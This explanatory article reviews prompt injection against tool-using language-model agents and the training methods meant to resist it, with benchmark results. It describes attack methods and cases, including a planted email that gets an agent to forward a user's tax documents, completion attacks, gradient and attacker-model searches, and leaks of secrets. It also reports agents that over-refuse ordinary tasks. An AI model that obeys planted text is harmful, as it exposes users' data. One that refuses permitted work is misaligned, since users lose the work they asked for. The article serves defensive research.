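# Training language models to resist prompt injection and protect user data when they act as agents

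## What prompt injection is and how resistance to it is measured

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as an email account, a browser or a terminal, and lets it carry out a task in several steps. These tools bring text written by strangers into the model's input. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document so that the model will carry them out with the access its user gave it. Developers defend against this partly with software around the model, such as filters and confirmation prompts, and partly with post-training, which shapes the model's behavior after its initial training to predict text. Estimates of how much post-training improves resistance depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

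### From an inbox to a leak

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which has an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for an agent to ignore the user's request and forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. Later, the user asks the agent to review the unread mail and summarise the key points.

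At first, the model's input holds the developer's system prompt and the user's request. The model produces a tool call, a short structured command that names a tool and its arguments, to open the unread messages. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the messages, including the attacker's, to the model's input. The model then generates its next action from all of this text. If it keeps to the request, it writes a summary. If it follows the planted instruction, it searches for the tax documents and calls the send function with the attacker's address as recipient. The mail service accepts the call because it comes from the user's own logged-in account.

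*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input at step t as H_t = (s, u, a_1 … a_{t−1}, o_1 … o_{t−1}), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are what the tools returned. The attacker can alter only the o's. But each o stays in the input for the rest of the task, so one poisoned email can influence every later step, including steps unrelated to that email.

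Prompt injection can leak private data when three conditions hold at once: the agent has access to the data, it reads content from someone untrusted, and it has a way to send data out. Simon Willison (2025) gave this combination its common name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Removing any one of the conditions prevents the leak. An email tool can supply all three by itself, since anyone can write to the inbox. It is also hard to stop an agent from sending data out, because any web request can carry it, even one that loads an image.

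Meta turned the trifecta into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which says that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, which makes sense because an agent that deletes files does harm without sending anything. Meta offers the rule as a precaution until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, but an assistant that answers email needs all three properties to do its job. Its developer also can't simply forbid it to send tax documents, because the user may well want them to go to an accountant. (Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, deals with whether a flow of data suits its setting.) The safety of such an assistant therefore depends heavily on how the model responds to planted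 text, which training tries to change.

### Why a model takes data for instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never interprets data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and instructions and data are both just tokens. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage instead of relying on a complete fix. OpenAI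 likewise does not expect anyone to ever fully solve the problem.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in markers that give its role: system, user, the model's own output, or tool result. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these markers. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each kind of marker and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell which marker surrounded the passage. Only the marker varied, so the probe could not learn to detect anything else. Then they gave the models text that sounded like a user's but was inside tool markers. In one model, the probe rated this text 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe showed the least role confusion and 70% when it showed the most.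 This is a correlation, and text that sounds like a user's may work for other reasons too, but it fits the idea that the marker is only a weak cue among several.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model might resist. It might detect that the planted text came from a tool, in which case the wording should hardly matter. Or it might have learned that requests for password files usually mean an attack, in which case an unfamiliar request succeeds. Both produce the same behaviour on familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work the second way, partly because new attacks so often beat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. An earlier paper on the same question, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), formally defines the separation of instructions from data for models that answer a single prompt, and estimates it without access to the model's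 internals.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison complains that many people now use "prompt injection" for jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its developer forbids, a recipe for napalm for instance. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and a refusal is enough. Under indirect prompt injection, the kind in the tax example, the user is innocent and the attack arrives inside material that the agent must read to do its work. An agent that stops dead at the malicious email protects the tax documents but leaves the inbox unsummarised. It has to ignore the planted text and still use everything around it. (Direct prompt injection, a user message that tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer, is closer to a jailbreak in this respect.)

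The two may also work by different mechanisms. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a dummy secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except to one trusted host, and a web page to summarise that contained planted instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ignored every plainly worded request for the secret, but leaked it in 32% of trials when the page presented the leak as a routine part of the task. When Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule, the rate went to 38%, a smaller change than the gap between two identical runs of the experiment (32% and 40%). If the attack had worked by overcoming the rule, the rate should have risen much more. Apparently there was little refusal to overcome, and the model treated the planted text as part of its task. The result may not carry over to current agents, because the experiment tested one older model and allowed it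 only a single action.

### Three ways to train resistance

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the goal as an agent that carries out the user's intended task even when someone is trying to mislead it. Much of the training is based on the instruction hierarchy, which gives system instructions the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and then text returned by tools. Model developers have three main methods for teaching this kind of behaviour, all of which count as adversarial training when the training examples contain attacks.

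In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs an input containing planted text with a good response, then adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. For the tax email, the good response is the summary the model would have written without the malicious message. He et al. likewise describe training the model to take the same actions on the contaminated input as it took on the clean one.

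In preference optimisation, the developer supplies two responses to the same contaminated input, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. This gives the model an explicit example of the mistake, which supervised fine-tuning does not.

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions, usually in a simulated environment, and a program scores the outcome. The reward might be 1 if the agent finishes the summary without forwarding anything and 0 otherwise. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same case several times and gives each attempt the score A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the two successes score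 about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The method's weakness is that each attempt gets a single score, which doesn't show which step went wrong. He and colleagues warn that agents trained on such rewards can learn to over-refuse, abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious. A measure that counts only leaks will not detect this.

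### What the numbers measure

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures that recur in the later literature. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. An agent that halts at every planted instruction scores zero on both attack success rate and utility under attack, so attack success rate means little without the other two measures.

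Definitions of utility under attack vary slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent finished the user's task and the attack had no side effects, while He and colleagues require only that the agent finished the task. An agent that summarises the inbox as the user asked, but also forwards the tax documents as the attacker wanted, fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

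A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack. They suggested that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked.

Then there is the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

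1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred, and 95% after three hundred. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make that many attempts. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore much less safe than a 1% success rate per case after many attempts.

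Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go in either direction. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would have predicted 98% after only five. But 57% was an average over very unlike tasks, from sending a harmless email to a multi-step extortion scheme, and repetition does little for an attack that almost never works. (Four tasks that always succeed in the end and one that never does would also average 80%.)

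In Rahman and Kim's results, the formula errs in the other direction and underestimates the attacker's chance of success. They rewrote one attack on GPT-4o in five wordings, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 100% with a mean of 52%. The chance of at least one success was 52% with one wording, 82% with two and 96% with three, whereas the formula gives 77% for two and 89% for three. The formula is too low because each new try used a different wording from a small set, so the attacker never repeated one that had already failed.

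Both of these attackers used static attacks, which are written in advance and not revised for the model under test. An adaptive attack changes in response to how that model reacts, although He et al. note that machine-learning papers often call an attacker adaptive merely for knowing the defence. CAISI measured the difference on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against that particular model using one set of user tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these attacks succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to check who wrote the attacks behind any reported success rate, and when.

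### AgentDojo

CAISI ran these tests in AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. Most of the training experiments also include results on it. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an agent might work, with invented emails, files, bookings and bank accounts. A user task might be counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting hold of a security code. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

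| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, AgentDojo places the attack in text that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent must read to do its task, such as the body of an email. The agent's calls to simulated tools change the state of the environment. At the end, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a transfer of money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

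Attack success rates varied widely around the overall average. In the 2024 tests on GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel attack, which required two unrelated malicious actions, never succeeded. Scores from different years are only roughly comparable because the benchmark has changed. CAISI fixed bugs in the original cases and added attacker goals such as running a malicious program and stealing files in bulk, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

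Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add stronger attacks to the ones it comes with, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. A low success rate for the included attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

Defending an agent is in some ways easier in AgentDojo's test cases than in real work. The tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack in only 17% of the original cases. As a result, a simple filter that had GPT-4o choose its tools before reading any untrusted text cut the attack success rate to 7.5% without any training. An assistant that answers email could not give up its send function so easily. The original cases also each consist of a single task with a fresh context, so they could not test whether an agent resists a planted instruction to wait until a later request makes the necessary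 tools available.

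## Experiments with supervised and preference fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether post-training makes a model resist planted instructions is to fine-tune an open model on inputs that contain them, then run the same attacks before and after. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, some of them working with Meta, have developed four such methods since 2024: StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. In each paper after the first, they also report what was wrong with an earlier method. This makes the series easy to follow, but it means most of the comparisons come from the inventors of the newer method.

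### Separate channels for instructions and data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. Ordinary software puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one token can join the text on either side into another. The model then has to learn to take instructions only from the prompt field.

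Models usually learn to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which is supervised training on requests paired with answers. Chen and colleagues saw this training as a core cause of the vulnerability, since it teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. They therefore did their own instruction tuning on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models that had only learned to predict text. They used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and left half of the examples unchanged to preserve utility. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and fake markers before the added instruction to make the original task look finished, which is known as a completion attack. The training target was always the answer to the original instruction.

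They tested the models on 208 tasks, with a planted instruction to print a particular word. The best completion attack succeeded in 96% of cases on the undefended Llama model and in none after training. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either trained model. Training accounts for at least part of this improvement, because the success rate of completion attacks with slightly altered markers, which get past the filter, also fell from 96% to 1%. The defence hardly changed the models' utility. GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of an older reference model 67.2% of the time before the defence and 67.6% after, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

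Attacks optimised for each case did much better. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses a second language model to rewrite the injection repeatedly. Training cut its success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the attack work, still succeeded in 58% of cases on the trained Llama model and 56% on the trained Mistral model.

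### A faithful answer and a hijacked one

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed part of this weakness on the supervised loss, the quantity that StruQ's training minimises:

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y_w | x).

Here x is the input with the planted text, y_w is the answer the developer wants, and π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives that answer. In one training example, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task in the data. The data contains a request for a way to determine whether a number is prime, followed by a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The faithful answer, y_w, is the function, and the hijacked answer, y_l, is that dinosaurs are extinct.

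Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with a log probability of −20 for the function and −10 for the dinosaur answer. The supervised loss is 20. If training raises the function's log probability to −15, the loss falls to 15 regardless of what happens to the dinosaur answer, which may stay at −10 and remain more probable. In a classifier with two labels, raising one label's probability lowers the other's, but a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible answers of length L, so raising the probability of one may have little effect on any other particular answer.

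SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss includes both answers:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, β is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. At the start, π_θ and π_ref are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If only the function improves, from −20 to −15, the bracket is 5 and the loss is 0.47. If the dinosaur answer also drops from −10 to −50, the bracket is 45 and the loss is 0.01. Most of the reduction here comes from making the hijacked answer less likely, which the supervised loss ignores.

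Training could also simply maximize the difference between the log probabilities of the faithful and hijacked answers, but models trained that way tend to become incoherent. DPO's loss flattens out once the gap is large, and it counts only changes relative to the original model. When Chen and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-7B, hijacked answers had an average log probability of about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign, with no harm to the faithful ones.

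Chen and colleagues then applied StruQ and SecAlign to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already instruction-tuned. The strongest optimised attack succeeded in 89% of cases on Mistral and 97% on Llama before any defence, 27% and 45% after StruQ, and 1% and 8% after SecAlign. SecAlign did not lower the models' scores for general answer quality. It lowered scores on knowledge tests by two or three percentage points, but these tests were run on versions trained from the base models.

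Nobody had to write attacks for this training set. A program picks a second example at random and plants its instruction in the data of the first, directly in 90% of cases and as a completion attack in the rest. The second example's answer becomes y_l. This is cheap, but it departs from standard adversarial training, which solves

min_θ E [ max_{x ∈ C} L(θ, x, y) ],

where C is the set of contaminated inputs an attacker could make from a given example, y is the target answer and E is the average over examples. The inner maximum means that the model trains on the worst attack against its current weights. SecAlign replaces this with a template that stays the same however the model changes, because GCG needed more than half an hour per example. The low loss at the end of training therefore covers only the kinds of attack the template can produce.

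### Shortcuts in the training data

SecAlign also appeared to protect agents. It cut the attack success rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 76% to zero on InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 simulated tool calls. But InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent can still do ordinary work.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that an agent trained with SecAlign often could not complete user tasks. When they applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to zero, but the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% (58 of 97) to 6.2% (6 of 97).

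They traced part of the problem to the position of the planted text. SecAlign always put it at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system prompt, so the model ignored the user. A model trained with planted text only at the end returned an empty message when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

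Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also has the undefended model generate its own training answers, because those in the Alpaca set came from text-davinci-003, an outdated OpenAI model, and some of the training went into copying that model's style. The undefended model generates y_w from the clean input and y_l from the planted request alone. It doesn't have to be secure to do this, since it never receives both together.

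Chen and colleagues tried several combinations on Llama-3.3-70B. The results below use SEP, the test set from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. It has 9,100 single-prompt tasks, each with a different planted request.

| Position of planted text | Author of the answers | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
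| End only (SecAlign) | text-davinci-003 | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Start or end (Meta-SecAlign) | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

Either change alone raised benign utility only to 15.5%, but both together raised it to 84.5%. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama-3.3-70B, yet its answers made worse training data, apparently because they were less like what the trained model would have written. The starting model and the tests were the same in every row, so apart from chance variation between training runs, the differences must come from the training examples. The main strength of experiments on open models is that outsiders can change one part of the training at a time, which they can't do with a commercial model.

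The undefended Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck repeating one. Training happened to stop this, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish, so the jump from 59.8% to 84.5% does not mean that defensive training generally improves agents. On Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, benign utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%. On WASP, a web-browsing test with 37 tasks, the trained Llama model completed one task fewer than the original. Complete hijackings fell from 2.4% to zero, but 2.4% was only two cases out of 84.

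In the AgentDojo tests, the software repeated the user's request after each tool result, for the undefended model as well as the trained ones. This repetition improves both security and utility, so the results are not due to training alone.

A model trained to ignore planted instructions might lose the ability to work with any text that contains commands, such as a recipe or a manual. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to paraphrase imperative sentences. The trained Llama-3.3-70B paraphrased 79% of them correctly, compared with 20% for the undefended model, which tended to follow the commands instead. On this task at least, training taught the model to process commands as text rather than carry them out.

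Moving the planted text removes one shortcut, but there are others. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes three in models with supervised defences: they reject harmless text because it comes late in the prompt or because it contains words common in attack examples, and they do worse on topics missing from the defensive training. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, argue that defences trained on a fixed set of explicit injections fail when the attacker builds the malicious aim into a plausible workflow and delays it for several turns.

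The StruQ experiments had already given some evidence for this. In 68% of the TAP attacks on the trained models, the planted text was closely related in meaning to the user's task. The planted text in the training set came from random examples and usually had nothing to do with the task. A model can therefore do well in training by ignoring whatever is off topic, such as a question about dinosaurs in a request for code, but this doesn't protect it from a planted request for tax documents in an email about taxes. Rahman and Kim's disguised requests, which presented the leak as a routine part of the job, exploited the same weakness in GPT-4o.

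### Learning from the model's own outputs

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all train on answers written in advance. This is a particular problem for agents, because their mistakes can build up over several steps. He and colleagues write the supervised loss for an agent as

L_SFT = −E [ Σ_{t=1…T} log π_θ(a_t | H′_t) ],

where a_t is the action the original model took at step t of a successful run without an attack, T is the number of steps, and E averages over the training attacks. H′_t is the input at that step after the developer has added planted text to the tool results. It also contains the recorded actions from all the earlier steps, which were correct. During training, then, the model only ever predicts the next step of a task that has gone well so far.

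When the model is in use, its input contains its own earlier actions instead of the recorded ones. If it is summarising an inbox and wrongly begins searching for tax documents, or stops reading because an ordinary email contains a command, no training example shows how to get back to the summary. Imitating the recorded run also gives the model no feedback on either mistake.

He and colleagues think this is a likely reason why supervised training reduced their agents' utility so much. They fine-tuned two small models on attacks that other models had generated in one set of environments, then tested them on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. Qwen3-4B's benign utility fell from 62% to between 49% and 54%, depending on which attacks it had trained on, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 40% to about 16%. After reinforcement learning on the same attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 55–61% and Llama 26–30%. Letting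 the models try their own actions evidently helped, though Llama's utility still fell considerably.

Preference pairs add a fixed example of what not to do, but a model often writes the Python function and then also answers the dinosaur question. This mixed response matches neither the preferred response (y_w) nor the rejected one (y_l). Reinforcement learning can score it, but the function and the dinosaur answer get a single score.

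Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score each token separately. The model being trained, called the student, first answers the contaminated input. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, then reads the clean version of the input and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The score for token t is

A_t = log π_teacher(z_t | p_c, z_{<t}) − log π_θ(z_t | p_a, z_{<t}),

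where z_t is the token, z_{<t} is the part of the answer before it, p_c is the clean input and p_a is the attacked one. A positive score makes the token more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. This procedure is called on-policy distillation, "on-policy" because the student learns from answers that it wrote itself.

In the mixed response, the student and teacher might both give a token of the Python function a probability of 0.9, so its score is zero and training leaves it alone. When the student starts to answer the question about dinosaurs, it might give the first token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher, whose input doesn't contain that question, gives it 0.0001. The score is then log(0.0001/0.5), or about −8.5. The penalty should fall mainly on the first few words, since even the teacher would give a high probability to a word like "extinct" after "dinosaurs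 are". The developer doesn't have to judge whether the attack succeeded, because the clean input already determines what a good answer looks like. This teacher can be used only in training, where the developer inserted the injected text and so knows how to remove it.

Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and reinforcement learning by GRPO. All three started from Qwen3.6-27B. In the table, a SEP case counts as a successful attack if any of six template attacks or any of ten attempts by PISmith succeeds. PISmith is an attacker model that they trained separately against each defended model.

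| | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP attack success, six templates | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| SEP attack success, PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo attack success, one template | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| AgentDojo benign utility | 92.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo utility under attack | 74.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |

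The drop from 94% to 9% against PISmith is the largest gain in this line of work. It also complicates the case against templates, because SecOPD trained on the same simple kinds of planted text as Meta-SecAlign. Templates may have limited the earlier methods partly because those methods learned too little from each example. The comparison with GRPO is less well controlled because GRPO's training data contained a larger share of completion attacks.

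For agents, SecOPD's advantage is much less clear. Its 4.7% attack success rate on AgentDojo means about 45 successful attacks out of 949, against 52 for Meta-SecAlign. Under attack, it completed fewer of the users' tasks than Meta-SecAlign did. In the Slack setting, a quarter of the attacks on it succeeded, and it finished only half of the user's tasks, fewer than the model with no defence. SecOPD also trains the model to reason as if the planted text weren't there, so its written reasoning gives no sign that it has met an attack. Peng and colleagues point out that this could hamper software that monitors the reasoning for attacks.

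Small differences between such tables deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B and measured attack success rates of 6.4% on SEP and 2.2% on AgentDojo. Peng and colleagues got 28.9% and 5.5% for the same method and model. The test procedures differed in several ways, including that Chen and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, while Peng and colleagues left it on for AgentDojo.

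### Attackers who adapt

Before-and-after experiments on an open model can show that training made it more resistant to the attacks tested, but not how it will do against an attacker who studies it and tries something else. In Peng and colleagues' tests of Meta-SecAlign on SEP tasks, a completion attack with markers adjusted to the model succeeded 5.5% of the time, a result that on its own would have made the defence look nearly complete. On the same tasks, the six templates together succeeded 28.9% of the time and PISmith 94.0%.

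Open weights let researchers attack a trained model harder than most outsiders could attack a commercial one. Chen and colleagues ran GCG, which needs access to the weights, against Meta-SecAlign. The attack succeeded in 21% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 47% on Llama-3.3-70B, down from 87% and 98% before training. The researchers acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign is also vulnerable to search-based attacks like those in *The Attacker Moves Second* and to trained attackers such as PISmith and RL-Hammer.

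SecOPD's 9% is a better result, but it comes from PISmith's attacks on single-prompt text tasks, where an attack succeeded if the model answered an extra request. On AgentDojo, Peng and colleagues used only one static attack. Their results therefore don't show whether a SecOPD agent with access to someone's email would resist an attacker who adapts.

In *SecPO* (2026), the newest work in this line, a language model attacks the defended model during training. It proposes several injections for each training example, a second model judges which one comes closest to hijacking the current version of the defended model, and training continues on that one. This approximates the inner maximum that SecAlign left out. In 2024, Chen and colleagues estimated that doing this with GCG would take thousands of GPU hours even on a small dataset. SecPO searches with language models instead and needs 288 GPU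 hours for Llama-3.1-8B (18 hours on 16 GPUs). However, the defended model trains only against attacks that the attacker model finds.

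## Experiments with reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions

The Berkeley methods teach a model to ignore every instruction in one part of its input, but in many conflicts the model should ignore only some of them. If a developer forbids an assistant to give legal advice and a user asks for it in Spanish, the assistant should withhold the advice but still answer in Spanish. Since 2024, researchers at OpenAI have trained models to rank instructions by their source and to ignore only those that conflict with an instruction from a higher-ranked source. Their newest training tasks are mostly short text conflicts, so the work's value for agents depends on how well the training transfers to tool use.

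### The instruction hierarchy of 2024

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, attributed prompt injection to the lack of privilege levels for instructions. Language models treated a stranger's text much like the developer's, whereas an operating system gives full access only to trusted code. Their proposed hierarchy had only three levels: system messages, users' messages and tool results.

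The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is "aligned" with the higher-ranking ones. For example, if the system message sets up a chatbot that sells cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned with it. A demand to sell a car for $1 is "misaligned". The model should ignore misaligned instructions if possible, and otherwise refuse to comply.

Each kind needed its own training data. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. Wallace and colleagues put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the usual target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. (SecOPD's teacher, which reads only the clean input, is a later version of the same idea.)

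The researchers assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a tool result is misaligned. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the target model to answer as if the planted text were absent.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with supervised examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compared it with a version fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. The largest gain, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system message. Robustness also rose by up to 34% on attacks that they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Merely describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.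 All the tests used ready-made attacks, and the researchers expected that stronger ones would still succeed.

### A rule for conflicts

OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, expressed the resulting hierarchy as a rule about sets of answers. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

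B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if at least one response is in both sets, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal the PIN 1234, and the user asks for it. After the system message, the allowed set contains every response without "1234". Only responses with "1234" would satisfy the user's request, so the request leaves the allowed set unchanged, and the model may give any response without the PIN, such as a refusal. If the user had asked for a poem about locksmiths instead, the allowed set would have shrunk to poems about locksmiths that don't contain "1234".

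This rule handles the tax email less well. The planted instruction to forward the tax documents is compatible with the user's request to summarise the inbox, so the formula, read literally, requires the agent to do both. Something else has to exclude the planted instruction, such as a system message that forbids sending files to strangers, or the assumption by Wallace and colleagues that instructions in tool results never count. Guo and colleagues describe tool results as untrusted, but their formula has no term for this.

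### Simple tasks with a program as judge

IH-Challenge is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning on such conflicts. Guo and colleagues designed it around three principles.

The tasks should be easy apart from the conflict, because a model that fails at a hard task may fail for reasons unrelated to the ranking of instructions. An attacker could exploit this by turning a simple counting exercise into one with thousands of words. The model would then fail without learning anything about the instruction hierarchy.

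A short Python program should be able to grade every response. For the PIN task, it only has to check whether the four digits appear. The program works whatever the attacker writes, because the attacker controls only the lower-ranking message and passing depends only on the higher-ranking instruction. A language model is a less reliable judge. In one example, the system message asked for a label in lower case and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge scored this as a win for the attacker.

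Finally, no shortcut should earn a high reward on all the tasks. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" would do very well if every task involved protecting a password. IH-Challenge therefore has four kinds of task:

- Single-constraint tasks have one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN.
- Multi-constraint tasks combine two to six of these rules.
- Input-conditioned tasks require the model to find something in a message, such as the last city it names, and report it in a strict format.
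- Anti-over-refusal tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden. In one, the model has a secret PIN and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. The attacker rewords the request to sound suspicious, and the model fails if it refuses.

A language model drafted the tasks, each with a grading program and sample responses that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks whose programs graded the samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

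The lower-ranking message stays blank until training, when an attacker model without safety guardrails writes it. The attacker tests a draft on the current version of the defender. The grading program returns whether the attack worked, sometimes with the defender's response, and the attacker revises its message. The attacker can stop at any point or continue until it runs out of tests. Its final message goes into the training case, the defender answers several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the grading program more likely.

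The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks still get harder because it revises them against an improving defender. This approximates the inner maximum of adversarial training, as SecPO does. SecPO picks the best of several proposals, while this attacker can also learn from its failures within a case.

### GPT-5 Mini before and after

Guo and colleagues used IH-Challenge to fine-tune GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. In the table, robustness is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction. TensorTrust is a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password or say a forbidden phrase.

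| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
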